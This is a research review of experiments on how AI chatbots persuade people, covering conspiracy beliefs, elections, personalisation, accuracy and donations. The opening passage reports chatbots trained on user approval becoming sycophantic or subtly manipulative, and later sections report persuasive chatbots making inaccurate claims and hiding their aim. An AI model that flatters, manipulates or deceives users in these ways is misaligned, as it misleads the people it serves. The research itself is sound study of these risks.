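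Concern for its reputation can lead a company to fix a problem that others notice first, as when OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic ChatGPT update in 2025. Companies also compete on trust. Early in 2026 Anthropic was marketing its refusal to run ads, Search Engine Journal reported, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that Google had no current plans for ads in Gemini. He argued that people's trust in an assistant is more personal than their trust in a search engine. Companies can change these positions if advertising proves profitable enough.

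Developers can also train against sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from making the chatbot more sycophantic than it was at the start. They proved that this is the smallest correction that would work, but did not test it in training. The method would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which can be as subtle as choosing which facts to mention.

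Less targeted remedies have had mixed results. When Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety training to their simulation, the chatbot did better on safety tests but remained almost as manipulative. Using another AI model to filter bad conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that developers can at least weaken the influence of user approval on chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into distorting a user's beliefs or taking over the user's decisions, had Claude write 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select among them. Selection made replies that did these things neither much more nor much less common, whereas users'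 thumbs-up ratings had clearly favoured them. The prompts were artificial, and the AI that graded the replies was sometimes inconsistent. Developers also now train chatbots on examples generated from written principles, so a finished chatbot may behave better than its reward model alone would suggest.

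## Survey experiments: how far one conversation moves beliefs

In most survey experiments, researchers instruct the chatbot to change people's minds, though training may also make a chatbot persuasive by accident. How far people shift depends heavily on the subject. In one experiment, likely Harris voters moved less than 2 points out of 100 towards Donald Trump. In another, people who believed a conspiracy theory became less confident in it, by about 13 points.

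### Conspiracy theories

Much of this research follows a method that Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) introduced in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their evidence for it. An AI model turned each description into a short statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory and addressed their evidence. A control group chatted with the model about an unrelated topic.

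Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent and was still lower by about that much two months later. This surprised many researchers, because earlier corrections usually had modest effects, especially on committed believers. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the chatbot's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues issued corrected data, which reduced the number of believers in the main analysis from 2,190 to 2,044. The corrected data still showed the 20 percent drop and its persistence.

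In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand repeated the experiment in two new studies. In the second, which had 903 participants, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after a conversation with GPT-5.2, a newer model. In the control group, which discussed subjects such as cats and dogs, it fell by only 1.4 points. That small drop makes it likely that most of the 10-point drop Boissin and colleagues found, without a control group, was genuine. Even so, the average participant still thought the theory more likely true than false. Of those who had leaned towards believing it, 23 percent ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5 percent in the control group.

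In SDs these effects look larger than they do in points, partly because of who takes part. The researchers only analyse people who start at 50 or above, which squeezes the first set of answers into the top half of the scale. Their SD in the second study was about 15 points, so the effect was:

(14.6 − 1.4) ÷ 15 ≈ 0.88

The answers were more spread out after the conversation, because some people had changed their answers a lot and others had not. In the first of the two studies, the standard deviation of the answers after the conversation was 24.6 points. Dividing by that instead would give an effect of about 0.54.

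The two original experiments had effects of 0.79 and 1.15 SD. The *AI Trials Observatory* (November 2026), a review of randomised trials that Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg wrote and intend to keep up to date, gives a lower average. Velez and colleagues report its estimate as a 0.45 SD reduction in conspiracy beliefs across nine trials. Some of the gap may come from which SD was used, and some from weaker results in later trials.

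The same kind of conversation can also strengthen a conspiracy belief. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies in which participants named a theory they were unsure about, and researchers randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. If the chatbot had deceived participants, the researchers told them afterwards and had it correct its false claims in a second conversation.

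### Candidates in three elections

People may care more about which side they are on in an election than about being right about a conspiracy theory. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). About two months before the 2024 presidential election, they recruited 2,306 US citizens and asked how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). They then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that supported one of the two candidates. It was instructed to be respectful, rely on facts and tailor its arguments to the person's stated preferences. The conversation lasted three rounds of messages and about six minutes.

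Chatbots that focused on policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump, as Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. Chatbots that talked about the candidates' personalities moved voters less, and chatbots that supported someone's existing choice made little difference.

Few people changed how they planned to vote. A Trump supporter could feel slightly warmer towards Harris and still support Trump. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist at Purdue University, told Science News that the chatbot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not their view of their own (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

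Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. The Canadian chatbots supported either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and the Polish ones supported either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. This time the chatbots moved opponents of the candidate by about 10 points. David Rand, a senior author, called this "a shockingly large effect".

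American voters had already heard a great deal about Trump and may have had firmer opinions. An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs fits this explanation. Fewer people are likely to have had settled views on the measure, and the shift again reached double digits (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). But the countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that firmer opinions explain the difference.

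The researchers also used an AI model, validated against professional fact-checkers, to assess the chatbots' claims. Most were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to rely on facts. Some voters were therefore persuaded partly by false claims.

### Newer models, adverts and paid persuaders

The models have improved since. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven of them in two experiments with 19,145 people. The topics were whether immigrants in the country illegally should qualify for in-state tuition at state colleges, and whether the federal minimum wage should rise from $7.25 to $15 an hour. The researchers measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side afterwards, so the results are percentages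 of people, not points on a scale.

In August 2025 the researchers compared chatbots with campaign adverts. The chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, and an advert of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. The chatbots argued against the minimum wage increase and shifted 13.6 percent of people. A technical fault had left the advert on that topic blank, so the researchers used an earlier experiment to estimate its effect at 5.9 points.

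These results don't mean a chatbot is more persuasive per minute of attention, because in the median conversation it wrote 614 words, which take longer to read than the advert took to watch. But that earlier experiment, in a similar setting, found no significant difference between adverts and Claude 3.5, so the newer models do seem to have become more persuasive than adverts.

In November 2025 the researchers tested four models on another 6,157 people, and each chatbot argued against the participant's view. The researchers told some chatbots simply to persuade and others to persuade with facts and evidence.

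| Model | Average shift (percentage points) | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude is generally the most persuasive and Grok the least. The averages are uncertain because the effects varied a lot between topics and directions, and the 95 percent confidence interval for Claude runs from roughly 9 to 29 points. The gap between Claude and Grok is clearer on the minimum wage alone, where Claude shifted 16.7 percent of people and Grok 10.7 percent, each with a standard error of 1.4 points. But Claude's lead over GPT-5 depends on the instruction, and GPT-5 had the larger effect with the plain one.

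All four models had larger effects when they argued for the more liberal position. The difference may come from the models or from the participants, since only people who opposed a policy heard the case for it. Across both experiments, the researchers found only one conversation in which a model declined to argue its assigned side: Claude discussed both sides instead.

A person is a fairer comparison for a chatbot than an advert is, because a person can answer objections. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct answers on a quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Claude persuaded people more often in both directions, and those it steered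 towards wrong answers scored worse and earned less. The human persuaders were ordinary participants, though, and a trained negotiator or an experienced canvasser might have done better.

### How long the change lasts

Some of the change can fade before the conversation ends. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues asked people to rate their belief after every message from GPT-5. They sorted 84 participants into two groups by how their ratings moved. In one group, 44 people barely moved, while the other 40 shifted substantially early on and then drifted part of the way back. This kind of sorting produces groups even when people vary smoothly, so the real divide may be less sharp. Still, a modest average shift may come from a minority who move a long way and a majority who hardly move.

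Estimates of how much of the effect remains weeks later vary widely. In the US election experiment, about a third remained after a month. If the same fraction held for likely Trump voters, their shift of 3.9 points would have shrunk to about 1.3. Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test during the first weeks of their field experiment, paying participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. A chatbot that presented social media favourably moved opinions by 0.168 SD compared with one that gave a balanced view, and about 60 percent of that effect (0.101 SD) remained three weeks later. The effect on conspiracy beliefs has lasted best. Dropout is unlikely to explain this, at least in the short term, since about 78 percent of both the treated and the control group answered the first follow-up, about 12 days later.

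Voters in an election campaign keep hearing from both sides, which may gradually weaken a chatbot's effect, while someone who has dropped a conspiracy theory may rarely hear a new argument for it. The experiments didn't test this explanation. Chen and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, so it is unknown how much of the newer models' advantage would last.

One small study reports that changes in moral judgement last and even grow. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 people through the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Participants rated the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly, on a nine-point scale. They discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that tried to change their judgement and four with a neutral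 one. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Forty-seven of the participants rated the cases again about two weeks later.

Among those 47, the cases on which the chatbot urged leniency went from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up. The drop looks as though it grew, but ratings of the control cases also slipped, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then to 5.38. Subtracting the change in the control cases gives:

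- straight afterwards: 0.50 − 0.03 = 0.47 points
- two weeks later: 0.67 − 0.20 = 0.47 points

On these figures the effect held steady and did not grow. The difference between the two later ratings was not statistically significant either.

The way the chatbot chose its side is also a problem. When people rate something a second time, high ratings tend to fall and low ones to rise, so the chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they were likely to move anyway. The control cases can't rule out this drift as an explanation, because their average rating was close to the middle of the scale, where upward and downward drift would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out.

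They also conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, since people found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But someone can notice that a chatbot is pushing a view and still like it just as much. The study is a reason to run a larger one, but it is weak evidence that chatbots can permanently change people's values. It had few participants, nearly all of them young, and only 26 had any case on which the chatbot urged strictness.

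### Whether participants say what researchers want to hear

These experiments risk demand effects, in which participants answer as they think the researchers wish. Participants are paid to rate a belief, spend several minutes hearing why it is wrong, and then see the same question again. People can generally tell that the conversation is meant to change their minds. When Velez and colleagues gave participants one openly persuasive conversation, the participants rated that chatbot 1.55 SD higher than a neutral one on whether it was trying to persuade them. A participant who wanted to be helpful, or not to look stubborn, could easily change their rating a little.

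If this explained the results, a more obvious aim should produce a larger shift. In the first study of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 for those who were not warned. The groups were too small to detect a difference of less than about 6 points, but there was no sign that the warning increased the shift. Voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and the Americans among them moved only slightly.

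A more telling test used a chatbot instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning. It still told participants that their theory was false, so they could have guessed the answer the researchers wanted, but their belief fell by only 3.8 points. Even if that whole drop was politeness, about two-thirds of the ordinary effect would remain. This assumes that people are as willing to humour a weak argument as a strong one, which may not be true. They may feel more obliged to concede after hearing a long list of facts they can't answer.

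Politeness is a less plausible explanation when belief stays lower for two months, although participants know who sent the follow-up survey. Paying participants for correct answers gives cleaner evidence. In Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, quiz takers lost part of their earnings if they agreed with a wrong answer out of politeness, and Claude still misled them more often than human persuaders did.

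Demand effects probably inflate the numbers somewhat but are unlikely to account for most of the shift on factual questions. There is less evidence about these effects for political opinions, which have no correct answer that researchers could pay participants to give.

### Who would have the conversation

Survey experiments pay people to talk with a persuasive chatbot, so they can't show how many would do so without pay. Rand himself calls getting people to engage with the chatbot "a high bar to clear".

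The participants were also an unusual group. In the first study of *Just the Facts*, 3,988 people started the survey, and the researchers excluded 1,828 because they did not describe a conspiracy belief. After further checks, including for attention, 1,290 remained. The result applies to people who hold such a belief, will write it down for a stranger and stay to hear it challenged. The most committed believers may be the least likely to sign up for such a survey, but among participants, the effect held even for those who started out most certain.

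The size of the effect may also depend on who takes part. Velez and colleagues tested conversations about universal basic income on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinions by 0.56 SD and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82 SD. In their main experiment, one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject moved registered voters by 0.36 SD. The two tests differed in other respects, but if regular survey-takers are easier to persuade, a large part of this literature overstates how much a chatbot would persuade the average voter.

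Few ordinary conversations with a chatbot offer it a chance to change someone's political views. In the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, about 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. About one in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote. The people who bring up politics are probably those who follow it most closely, and they tend to be the hardest to persuade.

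## Experiments that isolate what makes a chatbot persuasive

An experiment that compares a persuasive conversation with no conversation measures the combined effect of everything in it. People might have changed their views because of the facts, because the chatbot tailored its case to them, because the model was large or specially trained, or because they thought a machine had nothing to gain. To find out which, researchers change one factor and keep the rest the same. So far, supplying facts has made the clearest difference, while tailoring and model size have mattered less than many people feared.

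### Three experiments with 19 models

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three large survey experiments in the UK. Participants rated political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot, which argued for one of a balanced set of 707 positions. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although people could stop after two turns and still be paid.

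The researchers varied which of 19 models people talked to, how the model was trained and instructed, and whether it was given information about the person. They then used AI models to find 466,769 factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations and rate each claim's accuracy. On a sample of the claims, these ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

The experiments had 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants, a total of 76,977. Many people took part in more than one, so there were 42,357 different people. This is why the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* gives nearly 77,000 participants, while other accounts give about 42,000.

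Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points further. GPT-4.5's message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation added 3.6. The messages therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

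### Model size and training

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the amount of computation used in pretraining. To separate the effect of size from that of post-training, they gave open models of different sizes the same training in conversation. Among these models, ten times as much pretraining computation was associated with a persuasive effect 1.8 points larger.

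Larger commercial models were not reliably more persuasive, probably because developers post-train their models in different ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), both probably much larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved them by 8.6 points. In a direct comparison, the gap between the two versions was 3.5 points. Both are thought to be the same size, so OpenAI's post-training is the likely reason. The researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points. They could not see what OpenAI had changed, and nothing suggests that it was trying to make the model more persuasive on politics.

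Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They had some models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this didn't make them significantly more persuasive. It worked better to use a reward model, which they trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the user's mind. The chatbot wrote at least 12 drafts per turn and, as in Chai's app, sent the one that scored highest.

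Choosing among a model's drafts raised the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 points, from a base of 7.3. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the small model Llama 3.1 8B went from about 6 points to about 9, which is presumably where their headline figure of a gain of up to 51 percent comes from. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. The method may therefore matter most to people who can't afford, or aren't allowed to use, the best commercial models.

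### Instructions to use facts

Each chatbot in these experiments had one of eight sets of instructions. The simplest was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or draw out the participant's views before arguing, a technique known as deep canvassing. The most effective was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. Chatbots with that instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27 percent more than the 8.3 points for chatbots with the simplest instruction.

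Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the plain instruction, but this doesn't show that they fail when people use them. Deep canvassing has durably changed attitudes in conversations between people, and it may depend on the feeling that someone is really listening.

Information density is the number of checkable factual claims a chatbot makes in a conversation. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts raised this number from fewer than 10 to more than 25. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight sets of instructions and estimated that each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all their combinations of model, training and instructions, information density explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

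These figures don't prove that more claims cause more persuasion. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts may also make replies more relevant or better argued. The reward model is a useful check. It added an average of 1.15 claims to each of the open models' conversations, which at 0.3 points each would give:

1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points

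The actual gain was 2.3 points, so most of it probably came from something else, such as a better choice of claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found a closer link between the number of claims and persuasion. An unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and constraints cut this to about 12. Across 13 groups, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasion. The link was just as close among the human persuaders alone. A chatbot's main advantage over a well-informed person may be that it can produce more facts in the same time.

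### What happens without facts

A more direct test is to remove the facts. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues started from their standard conversation about a conspiracy theory and changed one feature at a time. The table shows how many points belief fell in their first study, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 points |
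| No facts | The chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Inform only | The chatbot had to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The chatbot had to be as brief as it could while still persuading | 13.8 |
| Announced aim | Participants knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Debate | The researchers presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |

Only the version without facts differed clearly from the standard one. Two further versions, which changed how the researchers measured belief, also made no clear difference. But as with the announced aim, the groups were too small to detect anything but large differences.

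The chatbot without facts used stories, analogies and emotional appeals. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. In 91 percent of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. The experiment therefore compares evidence with emotional appeals, and the appeals did badly. Costello and colleagues note that chatbots also became much less persuasive to Canadian and Polish voters when Lin and colleagues kept them from using facts.

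The concise version is harder to square with the idea that every extra fact helps. It halved the length of the chatbot's side of the conversation, from 1,226 words to 588, and cut the number of claims from 26.2 to 17.7. If each claim were worth 0.3 points, as in the UK experiments, the effect should have shrunk by:

(26.2 − 17.7) × 0.30 ≈ 2.6 points

Instead it was slightly larger, with a 95 percent interval for the difference from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger. This may be because someone's belief in a conspiracy theory often depends on a few specific pieces of evidence. One good explanation of why the flag on the moon seemed to wave may be more persuasive than ten facts about Apollo. Opinions on policy involve more considerations on each side, so additional facts may continue to persuade. However, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites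 evidence that limiting the length of a model's replies can make them less persuasive.

The back-and-forth of conversation seems to have added little. In the second study, some participants received a single message that answered their own reasons for believing the theory. This was about 79 percent as effective as the full conversation, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 100 percent.

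### The cost in accuracy

Most of the claims in the UK experiments were accurate. The fact-checking model gave 81 percent of them a score above 50 out of 100. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. Overall, that version was 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 one. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

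The evidence suggests that false claims were a by-product of making more claims, rather than the reason these chatbots persuaded more people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. They also compared all the conditions in their experiments and found that, for a given total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Models that have to keep producing facts may make more false claims because they run out of accurate ones.

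Developers may be able to make chatbots more accurate without making them less persuasive. The models that imitated successful conversations became 4.9 percentage points more accurate, with no detectable change in persuasion. The position a chatbot defends probably also affects its accuracy. In the original conspiracy experiments, where the chatbot argued against theories that the evidence contradicts, a fact-checker found almost no errors.

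To estimate how persuasive a chatbot would be if a campaign trying to change as many minds as possible combined everything that worked, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. They averaged 22.5 claims, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent in the average condition. That works out to about 16 accurate and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about five and one.

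### Personalisation

Fears about personalised persuasion grew after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for claiming to have targeted voters individually in 2016. Tailoring an argument to each person adds little if the same argument works best on nearly everyone.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising. They gave some chatbots the participant's initial rating and the reasons behind it. They trained others on conversations paired with this information and nine further details, such as age and political party. They also gave all of these details to the reward model that chose replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5 percent, and no method added more than 1 point.

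An earlier experiment seemed to show a much larger benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the US hold short online debates on topics such as school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81 percent higher than in debates with a person who lacked them. That increase in odds would raise a 50 percent chance to 64 percent.

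That comparison changes two things at once, the debater and whether it has the details. A fair test of personalisation compares GPT-4 with the details to GPT-4 without them. The researchers first reported this difference as statistically significant, but in September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* for a calculation error. The personalised version had 49 percent higher odds, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3 percent lower to 128 percent higher. The result is compatible with a large benefit or one as small as Hackenburg and colleagues found.

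Other experiments tailored single messages. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles. In four studies with 1,788 participants, the matched messages had more influence than unmatched ones. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested political messages that GPT-4 had tailored to demographic attributes and found no advantage from tailoring.

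| Study | What the AI tailored to | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes with demographic and political details | The same chatbots without them | 0.43 points more out of 100 |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six personal details | A human opponent without them | 81% higher odds of agreement |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six personal details | GPT-4 without them | 49% higher odds, not significant |
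| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profile | ChatGPT messages that were not tailored | More influence |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic attributes | GPT-4 messages that were not tailored | No detectable advantage |

Much of the conflict may come from researchers meaning different things by personalisation. Age and party are crude guides to what will convince someone, and a model may also misjudge what people of a given age or party believe. A personality trait might be a better guide to the tone or appeal that suits someone. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with Teeny and Matz that the null result should not be treated as conclusive. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they pointed out that they had tested one model with one prompting approach, and said they expected others to find benefits.

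Researchers also mean different things by persuasion. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) asked people to rate how persuasive political adverts were, and found that people gave higher ratings to adverts that matched their own personality. An advert can strike someone as persuasive without changing their opinion, so such ratings may show benefits where before-and-after measures of opinion show none.

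The measured effect of personalisation also depends on the comparison group. Even without a profile of the user, a chatbot can respond to what they have just written. The "non-personalised" chatbots in the UK experiments did this, so the 0.43 points measure only the effect of the extra information. GPT-4 had less opportunity to respond this way in the debates, where its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage. With so little space, knowing which argument to pick may have helped more.

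In a single conversation, a short profile of the user seems to add little to what the chatbot learns from the user's replies. This evidence doesn't rule out that profiles built up over weeks of use could make a chatbot more persuasive, which only longer trials can test.

### The belief that one is talking to a machine

A chatbot might persuade people because they think of machines as neutral and well informed. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, by about 2 extra points for each step on a seven-point trust scale. But even people with low trust ended up 10.7 points less confident in their conspiracy theory than similar people in the control group.

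To test whether the AI label matters, Boissin and colleagues told some participants that the replies came from a human expert. Those participants' conspiracy beliefs fell about as much as those of participants who thought they were talking to an AI. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which the researchers expected the AI label to help. They concluded that the conversations worked despite the label.

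On matters of opinion, however, labeling a chatbot as an AI may make it more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

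In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought it had a fixed position or could not really hold an opinion. Tomaino suggests they therefore saw little point in objecting. This could matter because people who object also rehearse the arguments for their own side.

The debates with GPT-4 fit this pattern, since people who believed their opponent was an AI had 37 percent higher odds of moving towards its view. But as Salvi and colleagues point out, some may have guessed it was an AI because its arguments were so good.

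Tomaino's findings and those of Boissin and colleagues may both be right. Arguing with a human expert can seem as pointless as arguing with a machine, but replying to another participant can seem worthwhile. Objections may also matter less on factual questions, where a chatbot can answer them with evidence, than on the question of when to exercise. If Tomaino's explanation holds, labeling a chatbot as an AI will not necessarily make people more resistant to it.

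### Whether persuasion by many facts is rational

The conspiracy conversations were largely rational persuasion, since they worked mainly through evidence. When Costello and colleagues asked participants what had persuaded them, most cited facts and logic that addressed their own claims. People who said they were more willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence also changed their beliefs more, although they reported this willingness about 12 days after the conversation.

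If one of the most persuasive political conversations lasted the average nine minutes, the participant met a new claim every 24 seconds, which is too fast to check each one. Participants may have responded to the impression of a well-supported case as much as to the evidence in it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the total number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. The paper interprets this to mean that claims persuade whether or not they are accurate, which is plausible because people can't discount a false claim they have no reason to doubt. Some of the gap could still be measurement error, since judging whether a claim is true is harder than counting it.

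Someone who changes their mind after hearing apparently relevant evidence may be reasoning sensibly, even if some of that evidence is false. But the chatbot, with roughly seven false claims among 22, mixes rational persuasion with deception, whether or not anyone intended it to mislead and even if the accurate claims accounted for most of the effect.

Even true claims can mislead if they all favour one side, because a user who doesn't know about the chatbot's instructions will give them too much weight. This matters less for a conspiracy theory that nearly all the evidence contradicts than for a policy on which informed people disagree. A good test would show participants afterwards which claims were false and what the chatbot had left out, then ask for their opinion again. If most of the change in opinion remained, they would have had good reasons for it.

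## Experiments on money, purchases and manipulative tactics

Other experiments measure what people do after talking to a chatbot, such as whether they sign a petition, donate part of their pay or choose a particular product. Chatbots can change these choices too, at least when little is at stake. But the instructions that make a chatbot best at changing opinions are not always the ones that make it best at getting people to act.

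### Signing petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. The researchers asked each person about one real petition, on a cause such as electoral reform, facial recognition or the welfare of mother pigs. Most people first talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to win their signature without revealing that aim. A control group chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign. The researchers counted a signature only if the person completed every step.

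The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The effect on donations was smaller. In the first experiment, people could give part of a bonus of between 50p and £4 to the organisation behind the petition, and the conversation increased the average gift by 8p.

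Supplying facts had no special advantage in these experiments, although it was the most effective approach in the earlier ones on political opinions. In the first experiment, chatbots that focused on facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for chatbots with other instructions, but both kinds increased signatures by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). Of the eight strategies compared in the second experiment, facts about the issue did worst, at 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act gained 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments gained 20.6. A chatbot that could mix all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points.

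Even the weakest strategy worked well, and much of the effect may come from what the persuasive chatbots had in common. They all spent several minutes on the petition and urged the person to sign it, while the control group talked about something else. A chatbot that described the petition neutrally would have been a useful second control.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the versions that changed opinions most won the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Both estimates are rough. With only 15 combinations, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5, and the eight strategies differed too little in signatures for a strong pattern to show up. Still, the results suggest researchers can't assume that whatever changes opinions will also change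 behaviour.

One reason may be that the conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Like Facebook's election-day reminder, the chatbots seem to have got people to act on views they already held. For a campaign with many passive supporters, this could be more useful than changing minds.

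### Raising money against professionals

The final experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared the chatbot Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm. Between 2016 and 2023, the firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children, the charity in the experiment. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, and the most successful could win £1,000. The chatbot had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve.

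The 2,888 participants chatted by text without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control group that had a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and Claude increased it by 21.3p, a difference of 14.7p (95 percent confidence interval 11.3p to 18.1p). Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

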